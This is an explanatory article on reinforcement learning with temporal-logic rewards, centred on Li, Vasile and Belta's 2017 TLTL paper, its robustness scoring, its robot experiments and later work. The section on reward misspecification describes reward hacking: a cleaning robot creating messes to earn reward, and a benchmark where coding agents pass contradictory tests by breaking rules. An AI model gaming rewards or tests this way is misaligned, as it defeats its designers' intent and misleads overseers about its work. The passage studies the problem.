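# Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017)

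## Hand-written rewards and temporal logic before 2017

Reinforcement learning with temporal logic rewards is a way of training robots in which the designer writes the task as a logical formula, and a program turns the formula into the score that the robot learns to maximize. Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta proposed it in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, posted as a preprint in 2016 and published in 2017. They used temporal logic to address a long-standing problem, the difficulty of writing rewards by hand. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, and computer scientists had used it since the 1970s to reason about programs.

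In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a *state* (for a robot arm, the joint angles and velocities, say) and picks an *action* (a motor command), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that the agent does not know in advance. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its *policy*, and the sequence of states that one run produces is a *trajectory*. A *reward* function attaches numbers to what happens, usually step by step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total it can expect. If $R(\tau)$ is the reward for a whole trajectory $\tau$, the aim is the policy

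$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi E_\pi[R(\tau)].$$

Whatever the designer wants has to get into $R$, since the algorithm has no other information about the task.

### How a reward comes to mean the wrong thing

The simplest reward depends only on the outcome. Li, Vasile and Belta imagine a humanoid robot learning to drive a car with a reward based only on travel time. The robot would need an unacceptable number of trials to learn to use the pedals, steering wheel and transmission. Designers therefore add terms that guide the agent along the way, and they must decide how much weight to give each one.

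A common choice for a robot arm that must reach a goal without hitting two obstacles is a weighted sum of distances,

$$r = -c_1 d_g + c_2 (d_{o_1} + d_{o_2}),$$

where $d_g$ is the distance to the goal, $d_{o_1}$ and $d_{o_2}$ are the distances to the obstacles, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive weights. Take an invented layout in which the goal lies 1 meter from each obstacle, while a far corner lies 3 meters from the goal and 3.5 meters from each obstacle. Resting at the goal scores $2c_2$ and sitting in the corner scores $7c_2 - 3c_1$. With $c_1 = 3$ and $c_2 = 1$ the goal wins, 2 to −2. With both weights at 1 the corner wins, 4 to 2, and an agent that maximizes this reward will stay away from the goal altogether. If $c_2$ is close to zero the obstacles drop out of the sum, and the best path is the straight line to the goal even where it runs through one of them. The designer meant "reach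 the goal and never touch an obstacle", and neither weight translates any part of that sentence.

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, call such rewards "semantically ambiguous" for this reason. In practice, designers tune the weights until the behavior looks right, which is expensive when each attempt runs on a physical robot. Rewards are even harder to design for tasks whose steps must happen in a certain order. It is not obvious, for instance, what sum of distances would express their oven example: set the temperature and timer, preheat, open the door, put the item in, and close the door, without opening the door until preheating has finished.

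*Reward misspecification* occurs when a reward function fails to express what its designer wants. An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it exploits such a function to earn high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated this with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for cleaning up messes, it may "intentionally create work" to earn more. If it earns reward for not seeing any messes, it may close its eyes. Li, Vasile and Belta used the first version, in which a robot rewarded only for picking up trash learns to make a mess and then clean it. They use "reward hacking" loosely, for the whole difficulty of expressing a complex specification as a reward function. The narrower usage, as in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), separates the designer's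 mistake from the agent's exploitation of it. The distinction is useful here because a better language for rewards addresses the designer's mistake.

Later theory suggests that the mistake is hard to avoid entirely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. When neither is constant, some policy change raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return, though a given learning algorithm may not find it. The concern has since extended well beyond robots. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose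 coding tasks come with tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass all the tests only by breaking a rule.

### Always, eventually, until

Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), proposing it as a unified way to verify sequential and parallel programs. Earlier methods suited programs that compute an answer and halt. An operating system normally keeps running, so its correctness depends on what it does as it runs. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions, which lecture slides on the paper summarize as invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (one thing eventually leads to another).

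Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from true-or-false conditions, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and operators about time. "Always $\varphi$" requires $\varphi$ to hold at every moment from now on, as when a robot arm must stay outside an obstacle. "Eventually $\varphi$" requires $\varphi$ to hold at some moment, as when a gripper must reach a cup. "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" requires $\varphi$ to hold up to the moment when $\psi$ becomes true, as when an oven door must stay shut until preheating is done. "Next $\varphi$" requires $\varphi$ to hold at the following time step.

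The operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. "Eventually always at the charger" describes a robot that reaches the charger and stays there, whereas "always eventually at the charger" describes one that keeps returning, as a patrol would require. The cleaning robot's task might become "eventually always, the floor is clear". A robot that spills trash and picks it up again gains nothing under that formula, which does not count pickups.

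### From a verdict to a margin

A formula of this kind is either true or false of a trajectory. A reward of 1 for true and 0 for false would match the specification exactly, but the agent would learn from it very slowly. Li and Belta (2016), in *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks*, point out that an agent learning from the probability of satisfaction gets no "partial credit" for coming close. Until it first satisfies the formula, every failure earns the same reward, so its search is random.

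The remedy came from engineers with a different concern: checking simulated circuits and control systems, which involves real-valued signals, noise and approximate models. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler pointed out that if the requirement is $x \le c$, a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish a signal that exceeds the bound slightly from one that exceeds it by a large margin. They used signal temporal logic (STL), in which the basic conditions are inequalities on real-valued signals and the temporal operators have time bounds, such as "eventually, between 1 and 2 seconds from now".

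Their starting point was an idea from Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Picture the set of all signals that satisfy a formula. The robustness of a particular signal is, roughly, its distance from the boundary of that set, positive inside and negative outside. Computing this distance directly would be awkward, but one can build up a score from the parts of the formula. With each basic condition, or *predicate*, written as "$f(s)$ is below $c$", where $f$ is some function of the state, the rules are these:

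| Formula | Robustness $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| $f(s) < c$ | $c - f(s)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi)$ and $\rho(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of $\rho(\varphi)$ and $\rho(\psi)$ |
| always $\varphi$ | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi)$ over the time steps |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi)$ over the time steps |

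"Always" is an "and" over all time steps, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. To score "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", one takes, for each time step at which $\psi$ might hold, the smaller of $\psi$'s score at that step and $\varphi$'s lowest score before it. The formula's score is the largest of these values.

Li, Ma and Belta give a small example. The formula is "eventually $s$ lies between 5 and 10", and the trajectory is 11, 6, 7. "Between 5 and 10" is an "and" of two predicates, so each state scores the smaller of $10 - s$ and $s - 5$. That gives −1 for the state 11, which overshoots by one, then 1 for the state 6 and 2 for the state 7. "Eventually" takes the maximum:

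$$\rho = \max(-1, 1, 2) = 2.$$

Had the formula been "always", the minimum would apply and the same trajectory would score −1.

A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score that it violates it. The score's absolute value is a safety margin. Donzé and Maler restate a theorem of Fainekos and Pappas that if the robustness is $r$, then changing the predicates' underlying values by less than $|r|$ at every moment cannot change whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. In the example, shifting every state by less than 2 still leaves the last one between 5 and 10.

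This fixes one problem with the weighted sum. Multiplying both sides of a predicate by ten makes its score ten times larger but doesn't change the sign of the whole formula's robustness, so no choice of scale can turn a collision into a success. Scale still affects how two successes, or two failures, rank against each other. When a formula joins a distance in meters to an angle in degrees, the score is the numerically smaller margin, so it depends on the units the designer chose.

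Taking the minimum or maximum also discards much of the information in a signal. If the 6 in the example were −100, the score would still be 2, because only the best moment counts. Donzé and Maler noticed a similar problem with timing, where a signal that is positive for most of the permitted interval can get the same score as one with a single short spike. They added a second measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. The later work on learning used the first measure, the margin in space.

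### Learning from formulas, 2014 to 2016

Using temporal logic in reinforcement learning requires a way to handle memory. If the task is to visit A and then B, the right action in a corridor depends on whether the robot has already visited A, which can't be determined from its current position. The reward is *non-Markovian*, meaning that it depends on the history of the run.

Researchers working with LTL typically translated the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run as it unfolds and records the history relevant to the formula. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) paired every state of the MDP with every state of such an automaton. "In the corridor, A visited" and "in the corridor, A not visited" then become different states, so a reward that depends only on the current state is enough.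 Their automaton accepts an endless run if it passes through certain good states infinitely often and certain bad states only finitely often, so they gave a positive reward in the good states, a negative one in the bad states and zero elsewhere. They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, any reward-maximizing algorithm will find such a policy, given a suitable penalty and weight on future rewards.

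Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid where the agent had to keep visiting regions A and B and never enter C. Pairing the grid with the automaton turned its 25 cells into 150 states. The second test was a traffic network with two signalized intersections, where the pairing increased the number of states from 320 to 11,840. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model failed the specification, but further learning on the simulated "true" traffic produced one that often met it.

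Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, bounded how long learning takes. Their agent estimates the unknown transition probabilities by counting and steers toward states it has not yet visited often enough. The user chooses a confidence level and an error, and with that confidence the final policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within that error of the best possible. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the MDP and does not depend on the size of the automaton. On an example with eight states and an error of 0.01, the agent took 274,968 steps, although its policy had become optimal about 70,000 steps earlier. In effect, the reward is 1 on first reaching a state from which success can be guaranteed and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit.

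Belta's group brought in robustness. An early preprint, *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), stressed that STL formulas refer directly to a system's state space. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). Q-learning keeps a table with one value for each state-action pair and updates it after every step. STL's time bounds make the automaton construction difficult, so Aksaray and colleagues redefined the state as the agent's last few positions, enough to evaluate the inner part of the formula.

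A second obstacle was that Q-learning maximizes a sum of rewards, while robustness is a maximum or a minimum. They used the approximation

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta x_i},$$

which overshoots by at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$, and then dropped the logarithm, so that each step of an "eventually" task earns $e^{\beta\rho}$. That last move is shakier than they allow. Their argument is that the logarithm is an increasing function, but when outcomes are random, the policy with the highest expected value of a quantity need not have the highest expected logarithm of it. Their performance bounds lean on the two being the same.

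The experiment by Aksaray and colleagues is still the best early evidence that agents learn better when rewarded for robustness, the margin by which a formula is satisfied or violated, than for satisfaction alone. On a grid of 16 cells, the agent had to visit region A and region B within every window of two time steps. Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy to maximize the probability of satisfaction and another to maximize expected robustness, for 2,000 episodes each. In 500 test runs, the first satisfied the formula 73.2 percent of the time and the second 93.6 percent, so training for robustness gave a higher satisfaction rate than training for satisfaction itself. They attribute this to partial credit, which guides the search by rewarding the agent for coming closer to satisfying the formula. On an easier task, reaching one region of a 36-cell grid, the policies scored 99.9 and 100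 percent. The comparison covers only two small problems at a fixed training budget, and if the explanation is right, longer training should narrow the gap.

The table grows quickly as the agent remembers more positions. Remembering three turned 16 cells into 676 states. Li and Belta tried to limit this growth by splitting an STL task into subtasks, learning a policy for each and a further policy to choose among them, but their method still used tables. A robot arm's state is continuous, so it has to be divided into cells to fit in a table. If eight variables describe the arm and each is divided into ten intervals, there are a hundred million states before the agent remembers anything, and the motor commands are continuous too.

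Li, Vasile and Belta wrote that earlier methods were "constrained to discrete state and action spaces" and offered a rather limited set of temporal operators. They also objected that STL requires time bounds, which their own language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), does not. To their knowledge, theirs was the first paper to apply temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions.

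## The 2017 paper: the language, the reward and the experiments

Li and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in December 2016, with experiments only in simulation. A revision in March 2017 replaced the learning algorithm and added a physical robot, and the final version appeared that September at the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS) in Vancouver. The language, TLTL, and the rules that turn its formulas into rewards stayed the same throughout.

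### A language for finite runs

In the preprint, Li and colleagues set four requirements for a language of robot tasks. Its basic conditions should be predicates on the state, so that a designer can write "distance to the goal below 0.2" directly. It should have a continuous measure of satisfaction. It should apply to finite runs of any length, and it should allow time bounds without demanding them. Three existing languages each fell short somewhere:

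| Language | Predicates on the state | Robustness score | Finite runs | Optional time bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bounded LTL | no | no | yes | no |
| LTL on finite traces | no | no | yes | yes |
| TLTL | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Bounded LTL and LTL on finite traces start from true-or-false labels such as "at the goal", which provide no number for computing a margin. STL was the serious candidate, but having to set time limits was a practical drawback. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, the designer would have to decide how long the robot may take to open the door, place the bottle and close the door. If one of those limits is too tight for the motors, the robot fails at a task it could have done more slowly.

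Training runs have a fixed length, so a designer using STL could set the time bound on a lone "eventually" or "always" to that length. This doesn't work when one operator is inside another. For "eventually always at the goal", a designer using STL must specify how long the robot stays there. In TLTL, the inner "always" lasts until the end of the run, whenever the robot arrives. TLTL is a modest change to STL, and Li and colleagues note that a designer who wants time bounds can easily put them back.

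Most TLTL operators follow the scoring rules that Donzé and Maler used. Write $\rho_{a:b}(\varphi)$ for the robustness of $\varphi$ on the part of the run from step $a$ to step $b$. "Next", written $\bigcirc$, drops the first state and scores the rest:

$$\rho_{a:b}(\bigcirc\varphi) = \rho_{a+1:b}(\varphi), \qquad b > a.$$

"Until" ($\mathcal{U}$) and "then" ($\mathcal{T}$) differ in a single symbol:

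$$\rho_{a:b}(\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi) = \max_{a \le u < b}\ \min\Big(\rho_{u:b}(\psi),\ \min_{a \le v < u} \rho_{v:u}(\varphi)\Big)$$

$$\rho_{a:b}(\varphi\,\mathcal{T}\,\psi) = \max_{a \le u < b}\ \min\Big(\rho_{u:b}(\psi),\ \max_{a \le v < u} \rho_{v:u}(\varphi)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is a step at which $\psi$ might hold, and $v$ runs over the steps before it. With "then", $\varphi$ has to hold at only one of those earlier steps, not all of them. Suppose a robot passes through region A and then reaches region B at the third step. Its scores over the three steps are −1, 0.3 and −0.5 for "in A", and −2, −1 and 0.2 for "in B". "A until B" uses the worst earlier score for A, −1, so the formula fails with a score of −1. "A then B" uses the best earlier score for A, 0.3, and the formula holds with a score of 0.2.

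"A then B" requires only that some visit to A come before some visit to B, so a robot that goes to B, to A and back to B satisfies it. To forbid the first visit to B, the designer has to add "not B until A".

### From formula to reward

The first task in the published experiments is the one from which the weighted sum of distances came: reach a goal without touching either of two obstacles. In TLTL it reads

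$$\varphi_1 = \Diamond\Box(d_g < 0.2) \wedge \Box(d_{o_1} > r_{o_1} \wedge d_{o_2} > r_{o_2}),$$

where $\Diamond$ is "eventually", $\Box$ is "always", $\wedge$ is "and", and $r_{o_1}$ and $r_{o_2}$ are the obstacles' radii. In English: eventually always within 0.2 of the goal, and always clear of both obstacles. The scoring rules turn this line into the reward

$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_t \min_{t' \ge t}\,(0.2 - d_g^{t'}),\ \ \min_t\,(d_{o_1}^t - r_{o_1},\ d_{o_2}^t - r_{o_2})\Big).$$

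Here is an invented run of five steps. "Clearance" is the distance to the edge of the nearer obstacle.

| Step | Distance to goal | 0.2 minus distance | Lowest value from this step on | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

For the goal part, "always" takes the lowest value from each step onward, and "eventually" takes the highest of these. On a finite run this equals the value at the last step, so the goal part scores 0.15. The obstacle part scores 0.08, the narrowest clearance. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, so the whole run scores 0.08.

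The obstacle therefore limits the reward. Even if the gripper had stopped at the exact center of the goal, the reward would still have been 0.08. Only a wider path around the obstacle can raise it, until the clearance passes 0.15 and the goal becomes the limit. Li and colleagues see this as a strength because it concentrates learning on whichever part of the task is going worst. In a weighted sum, by contrast, progress on an easy part can make up for neglect of a hard one.

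### Learning from one score per run

Robustness gives one number for a completed run, so the learning algorithm has to work from that. The published paper uses relative entropy policy search (REPS). Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, designed it to prevent a common failure: if each update simply adopts the best action seen so far, exploration stops and the agent settles early on a mediocre policy. REPS looks for the highest expected reward among policies whose behavior stays close to the runs already sampled. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge, and the designer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on it. In the version for whole runs, the problem is

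$$\max_{p}\ E_{p(\tau)}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(p(\tau)\,\|\,q(\tau)) < \epsilon,$$

where $q$ is the distribution of runs under the current policy and $p$ is the new one. The solution gives each sampled run a weight proportional to $\exp(R(\tau)/\eta)$, and one round of learning goes as follows:

1. The robot performs a batch of runs with its current policy, which includes random noise.
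2. A program computes the robustness of each complete run.
3. Each run receives a weight proportional to $\exp(\rho/\eta)$, and the weights add up to 1.
4. The algorithm refits the policy to the weighted runs.

If three runs score 0.08, −0.2 and −0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.2, their weights are about 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04, so the new policy will mostly resemble the first run, which satisfied the formula. The designer sets $\eta$ indirectly, through the limit $\epsilon$. For these three runs, an $\epsilon$ of about 0.45 gives an $\eta$ of 0.2. A smaller $\epsilon$ would raise $\eta$ and make the weights more even. Peters and colleagues warn that an excessively large $\epsilon$ can destroy the policy.

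The policy is a "time-varying linear-Gaussian" one. At step $t$ the robot draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $K_t s_t + k_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. The matrix $K_t$, which sets how the action responds to the state, stays fixed. Learning changes only the offset $k_t$ and the noise:

$$k_t' = \sum_i p_i k_{i,t}, \qquad \Sigma_t' = \sum_i p_i (k_{i,t} - k_t')(k_{i,t} - k_t')^T,$$

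where $p_i$ is the weight of run $i$ and $k_{i,t}$ its offset at step $t$. If the three runs above used offsets of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 for one joint at some moment, the new offset is 0.89. The standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.21, so the robot explores less where its better runs agree.

Because this policy has separate parameters for each time step, it can use the time step in place of memory. A robot that normally reaches its first goal by step 150 can head for the second at step 151 without any record of having reached the first. The drawback of this policy is that every action in a run shares that run's single weight, so a good action in a bad run gets almost no weight. *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (2016), by Chebotar and colleagues, trains the same kind of policy but recomputes the weights at every time step from the cost still to come, so a good ending can still influence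 the policy when the run began badly. Li and colleagues could not do this with a temporal logic reward, which depends on the entire run.

In the December version, Li and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by rewarding each step with the change in robustness it produced. These changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the best policy remains the same. They tested this reward on four tasks for a simulated three-joint arm, using a neural network and a different algorithm, trust region policy optimization. Learning was faster and reached higher robustness than with a single reward at the end, although the gain was slight on the task with an ordered sequence of goals. But the step rewards were one-sided. "Eventually" takes a maximum, so a step that brings the robot closer than ever before is rewarded while a step away is not penalized, and under "always" a step can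 lower the score but not raise it. The published paper does not use this reward.

### Two simulated tasks

The published comparison uses a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane. Eight numbers describe its state (joint angles, joint velocities and the gripper's position), and the actions are three joint velocities. In the first task, the arm must satisfy $\varphi_1$. In the second, it must visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order while avoiding three obstacles. The formula for the second task chains the goals with "then", uses "until" clauses to forbid visiting green or blue too early, and includes a clause that forbids returning to a goal. Read literally, that last clause allows the gripper only one time step inside each goal.

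| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps per run | 200 | 500 |
| Learning iterations | 200 | 500 |
| Runs per iteration | 20 | 20 |
| Random seeds | 4 | 4 |

(The preprint's text gives 30 runs per iteration, its figure caption 20.)

Li and colleagues compared the TLTL reward with two hand-written rewards, one discrete and one continuous. In the first task, the discrete reward is 5 within 0.2 of the goal, −2 on touching an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. In the second, it is 5 for visiting goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 for an obstacle. The continuous reward is a weighted sum of distances in each task. For this reward they searched a grid of weights and reported the best result, and in the second task they also gave the agent a record of the goals already visited. Both hand-written rewards can be computed at each step, so they trained with each one twice, once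 using whole-run REPS and once using the step-by-step variant.

On the first task, a well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as TLTL. On the second, TLTL did considerably better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy because the agent so rarely received any reward. The step-by-step algorithm helped the hand-written rewards only slightly.

These results favor TLTL, but three features of the experiment weaken the evidence. The most important is that the learning curves plot TLTL robustness for every policy, although only one of the rewards trained policies for it. Li and colleagues chose this measure because returns on different scales are not comparable and positive robustness guarantees that a run satisfies the formula. The share of runs that satisfied the formula would also have allowed a comparison on a common scale and shown whether policies met the specification, without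 favoring large margins. Aksaray and colleagues had reported this share a year earlier, and their robustness-trained policy scored higher on it than a rival trained for that measure.

Later work shows how much the measure of success can matter. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to write STL formulas from videos of a task, trained robot policies on the formulas in simulation, and judged the policies by the benchmark's own success tests. Averaged over four manipulation tasks, the formula-based policies passed the test at some point in 85.8 percent of episodes, against 81.5 percent for policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. This is better evidence for rewards of this kind than a curve of robustness. But when the task was to stand a peg upright, the formula-based policy succeeded in 59 percent of episodes and the hand-written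 reward's policy in 98 percent. The formula required the robot to let go of the peg, while a policy could pass the benchmark's test with the peg still in the gripper. The formula-based policy might well have scored higher if both had been judged by the formula.

Four seeds is also a small number, because REPS depends heavily on the policy it starts from. When Peters and colleagues used it to choose strokes for a simulated table-tennis robot, a starting policy that succeeded 24 percent of the time improved to only 39 percent before it stalled, while a better starting policy reached 59 percent.

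Then there is the quality of the competition. A grid search can find the best weights for a reward but cannot repair its form, and the continuous reward for the second task has a defect that no weights remove. It is

$$r = -c_1 d_{\text{next}} + c_2 (d_{\text{other}_1} + d_{\text{other}_2}) + c_3 \sum_i d_{o_i},$$

where "next" is the goal due next and the "others" are the two goals to avoid for now. Suppose the goals lie 1 unit apart, and ignore the obstacles. Just outside the red goal, the arm earns about $-0.2c_1 + 2c_2$ per step. The moment it touches red, green becomes the next goal and the reward drops to about $-c_1 + 1.2c_2$. When the arm finally hovers just outside blue, it earns what it earned outside red. Visiting the goals costs reward on the way and gains almost nothing at the end, and a bonus for each goal reached would have been an obvious remedy. The wide margin on the second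 task is thus partly a margin over a poor reward. One can also count this in TLTL's favor, since specialists wrote that reward and tuned it with some care.

### Toast

The last experiment moved to hardware. Baxter, a two-armed research robot, had to put a piece of bread into a toaster, which meant learning both how to reach the slot and when to let go. The state had 21 dimensions: seven joint angles, seven joint velocities, the position and orientation of the gripper, and how far it was open. The eight action dimensions were the joint velocities and the desired gripper opening. The formula was

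$$\Box\neg(\psi_{table} \vee \psi_{toaster}) \wedge \Diamond\psi_{slot} \wedge (\psi_{closed}\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi_{slot}) \wedge \Box(\psi_{slot} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\Box\psi_{open}).$$

The robot must eventually reach the slot without ever hitting the table or the toaster. It must keep the gripper closed until it reaches the slot, and open from the next step on. (The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's.) Training took 80 iterations of 10 runs, each lasting around six seconds, for a total of about 80 minutes of motion.

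Li and colleagues then ran each trained policy 10 times. The TLTL policy succeeded every time, while the policy trained with a hand-written reward never learned to time the gripper and failed the task. This is the most convincing result in the paper because success meant getting the bread into the toaster, a measure that favors neither reward. The sample is small, however, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 percent. Under the TLTL policy, the arm quivered slightly as it moved because the formula did not limit joint effort. Li and colleagues suggest adding such limits.

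Li, Vasile and Belta blame the failure of the hand-written reward on its weights, which they tuned by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible. The form of the reward was again part of the problem. It combined the distance to the slot, the distance from the toaster and a gripper penalty $c_3|p_g|$, where $p_g$ runs from 0 (closed) to 100 (open). Once the gripper came within 0.03 of the slot, the penalty became $c_3|100 - p_g|$. A robot that correctly arrives with its gripper closed therefore goes from no penalty to a penalty of $100c_3$, which lasts until it opens the gripper. If it waits just outside that distance, it avoids the penalty and loses almost no other reward. A very small $c_3$ makes the approach worthwhile but gives the robot little reason to learn when to open the gripper.

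### The problem of scale

The toast formula compares gripper openings, on a scale of 0 to 100, with positions in space. If positions are in meters and the gripper counts as closed below 10, a gripper at 50 scores −40, while a collision 2 centimeters deep scores −0.02. The run earns −40 whether or not the arm hits the toaster, so the agent has no reason to avoid the toaster until it has mastered the gripper. When every part succeeds, the position margin determines the reward instead. For example, a gripper margin of 8 and a position margin of 0.01 give a reward of 0.01.

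Li and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst part of a task may make the reward "susceptible to scaling", and that "proper normalization is required". For the toast task they rescaled the gripper scores by hand to match the others, and they left automatic normalization to future work. Scores can have different ranges even when they share units. In the December version, they note that the condition that $s$ lies between 0 and 1 can score at most 0.5, while the condition that it lies between 0 and 0.1 can score at most 0.05. These ranges affect how much each part of the task counts. The designer no longer has to choose $c_1$ and $c_2$ but still has to choose scales, and a bad choice can keep the robot from learning.

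Vasile and Belta returned to the problem with Mehdipour in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). Their example is a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6 with the battery at 80, the two parts score 1 and 50. The robustness is the smaller score, 1, and would be the same for any battery level from 31 to 100. They call normalization "essential in practice" and rescale every signal to run from −1 to 1, which requires knowing its range in advance. They also replace the minimum and maximum with averages that keep the correct sign, so that every part of the formula and every time step affects the score.

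Atasever and colleagues automated the rescaling. They divide each formula's robustness by a typical magnitude, estimated from successful runs of the robot, and squash the result into the range from −1 to 1. Unlike the 2017 method, this requires successful runs before training starts. The step-by-step part of their reward is the mean over all the short formulas, which can be positive even when one formula fails. A robot can therefore make up for violating one requirement by doing well on the others, as it could under the weighted sum.

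## From whole-run scores to reward machines, 2017 to 2026

Later researchers worked on two limits of the TLTL reward. Its minimum and maximum operations are not smooth, so a learning algorithm cannot easily compute which small change to a run would raise the score. The score also depends on a run's whole history and is available only when the run ends.

### A smoother score

REPS, the algorithm of the first paper, needs only one number per run. The formula contains more information than that, because one can work out from it which way each recorded state would have to move for the score to rise. In September 2017 Li and colleagues introduced temporal logic policy search (TLPS) to use this information. They replaced the maximum with the log-sum-exp approximation that Aksaray and colleagues had used in Q-learning, and the minimum with its mirror image:

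$$\min(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta x_i}.$$

The true minimum depends on a single moment of the run, while the soft one also gives weight to moments that are nearly as bad. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true minimum. The soft minimum can only be too low and the soft maximum only too high, and the errors add up over the nested operations of a formula. If operation $i$ compares $N_i$ values, the smoothed score $\hat\rho$ satisfies

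$$\rho - \sum_{i \in \min} \frac{\log N_i}{\beta_i} \;\le\; \hat\rho \;\le\; \rho + \sum_{i \in \max} \frac{\log N_i}{\beta_i}.$$

With 200 time steps and $\beta = 9$, values from the paper's experiments, a smoothed "eventually" can overshoot the exact value by 0.59. A vehicle that stays half a unit outside its goal for the entire run would score about +0.09, so a positive smoothed score no longer guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. Li and colleagues also state that smoothing leaves the best trajectory unchanged once $\beta$ is large enough, but this is only approximately true. For example, the function $\min(x, -2x)$ peaks at 0, while its smoothed version peaks at $-\log 2/(3\beta)$, which approaches 0 as $\beta$ grows but never reaches it.

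Each round of TLPS shifts the recorded states of every sampled run a short distance in the direction that raises the smoothed score. It then fits a normal distribution to the shifted runs and weights each original run by its probability under that distribution. The policy update is the same weighted average as in the first paper. The shifts have to be short because they don't account for the laws of motion, so a long one might move a car sideways.

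The test used a simulated car with six state variables and two controls, speed and steering. The car had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and, in a harder task, visit three goals in order. Training took 50 iterations of 40 runs. TLPS and REPS did about equally well on the easy task, and TLPS learned faster and ended with a better policy on the harder one. Exact robustness is a fair measure because both methods train for some version of it. However, the easy task's result is harder to interpret because the smoothed score printed for it takes a soft minimum over time for the goal as well as the obstacle, which rewards being at the goal at every step, not just reaching it eventually.

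### What the policy has to remember

Smoothing doesn't help when the right action depends on where the robot has already been. Suppose a robot starts at (5, 0) and must visit (5, 10), return to (5, 0), and then go to (10, 0). It should go up from (5, 0) the first time and right the second time. A policy whose only input is the robot's position must treat both visits the same way, whatever the reward.

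The 2017 policy could use the time step in place of memory, but only if every run followed the same schedule. A robot delayed for fifty steps might head for its second goal before reaching the first. A neural network that receives only the current state doesn't even have the time step.

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) addressed the problem with the tool SPECTRL, presented in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Its language has four constructs: achieve a condition, do a task while ensuring a condition, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. A compiler turns the specification into a *task monitor*, a finite-state machine that records which subtasks the robot has finished. The monitor also stores margins in registers, such as the closest the robot has come to an obstacle. The policy receives the monitor's state and registers along with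 the robot's state.

SPECTRL gives partial credit in two ways. A finished run earns its robustness, computed for the moments at which the policy declared each subtask complete. An unfinished run that ends in monitor state $q$ earns

$$\max_j \alpha_j + 2C_u(d_q - D) + C_\ell,$$

where $\alpha_j$ measures how close the robot was at step $j$ to completing the next stage, $d_q$ is the number of stages behind it and $D$ is the total. The constant $C_u$ is a bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$ is below the score of any finished run. Because $\alpha$ can vary by at most $2C_u$, coming close to the next stage never earns more than reaching it.

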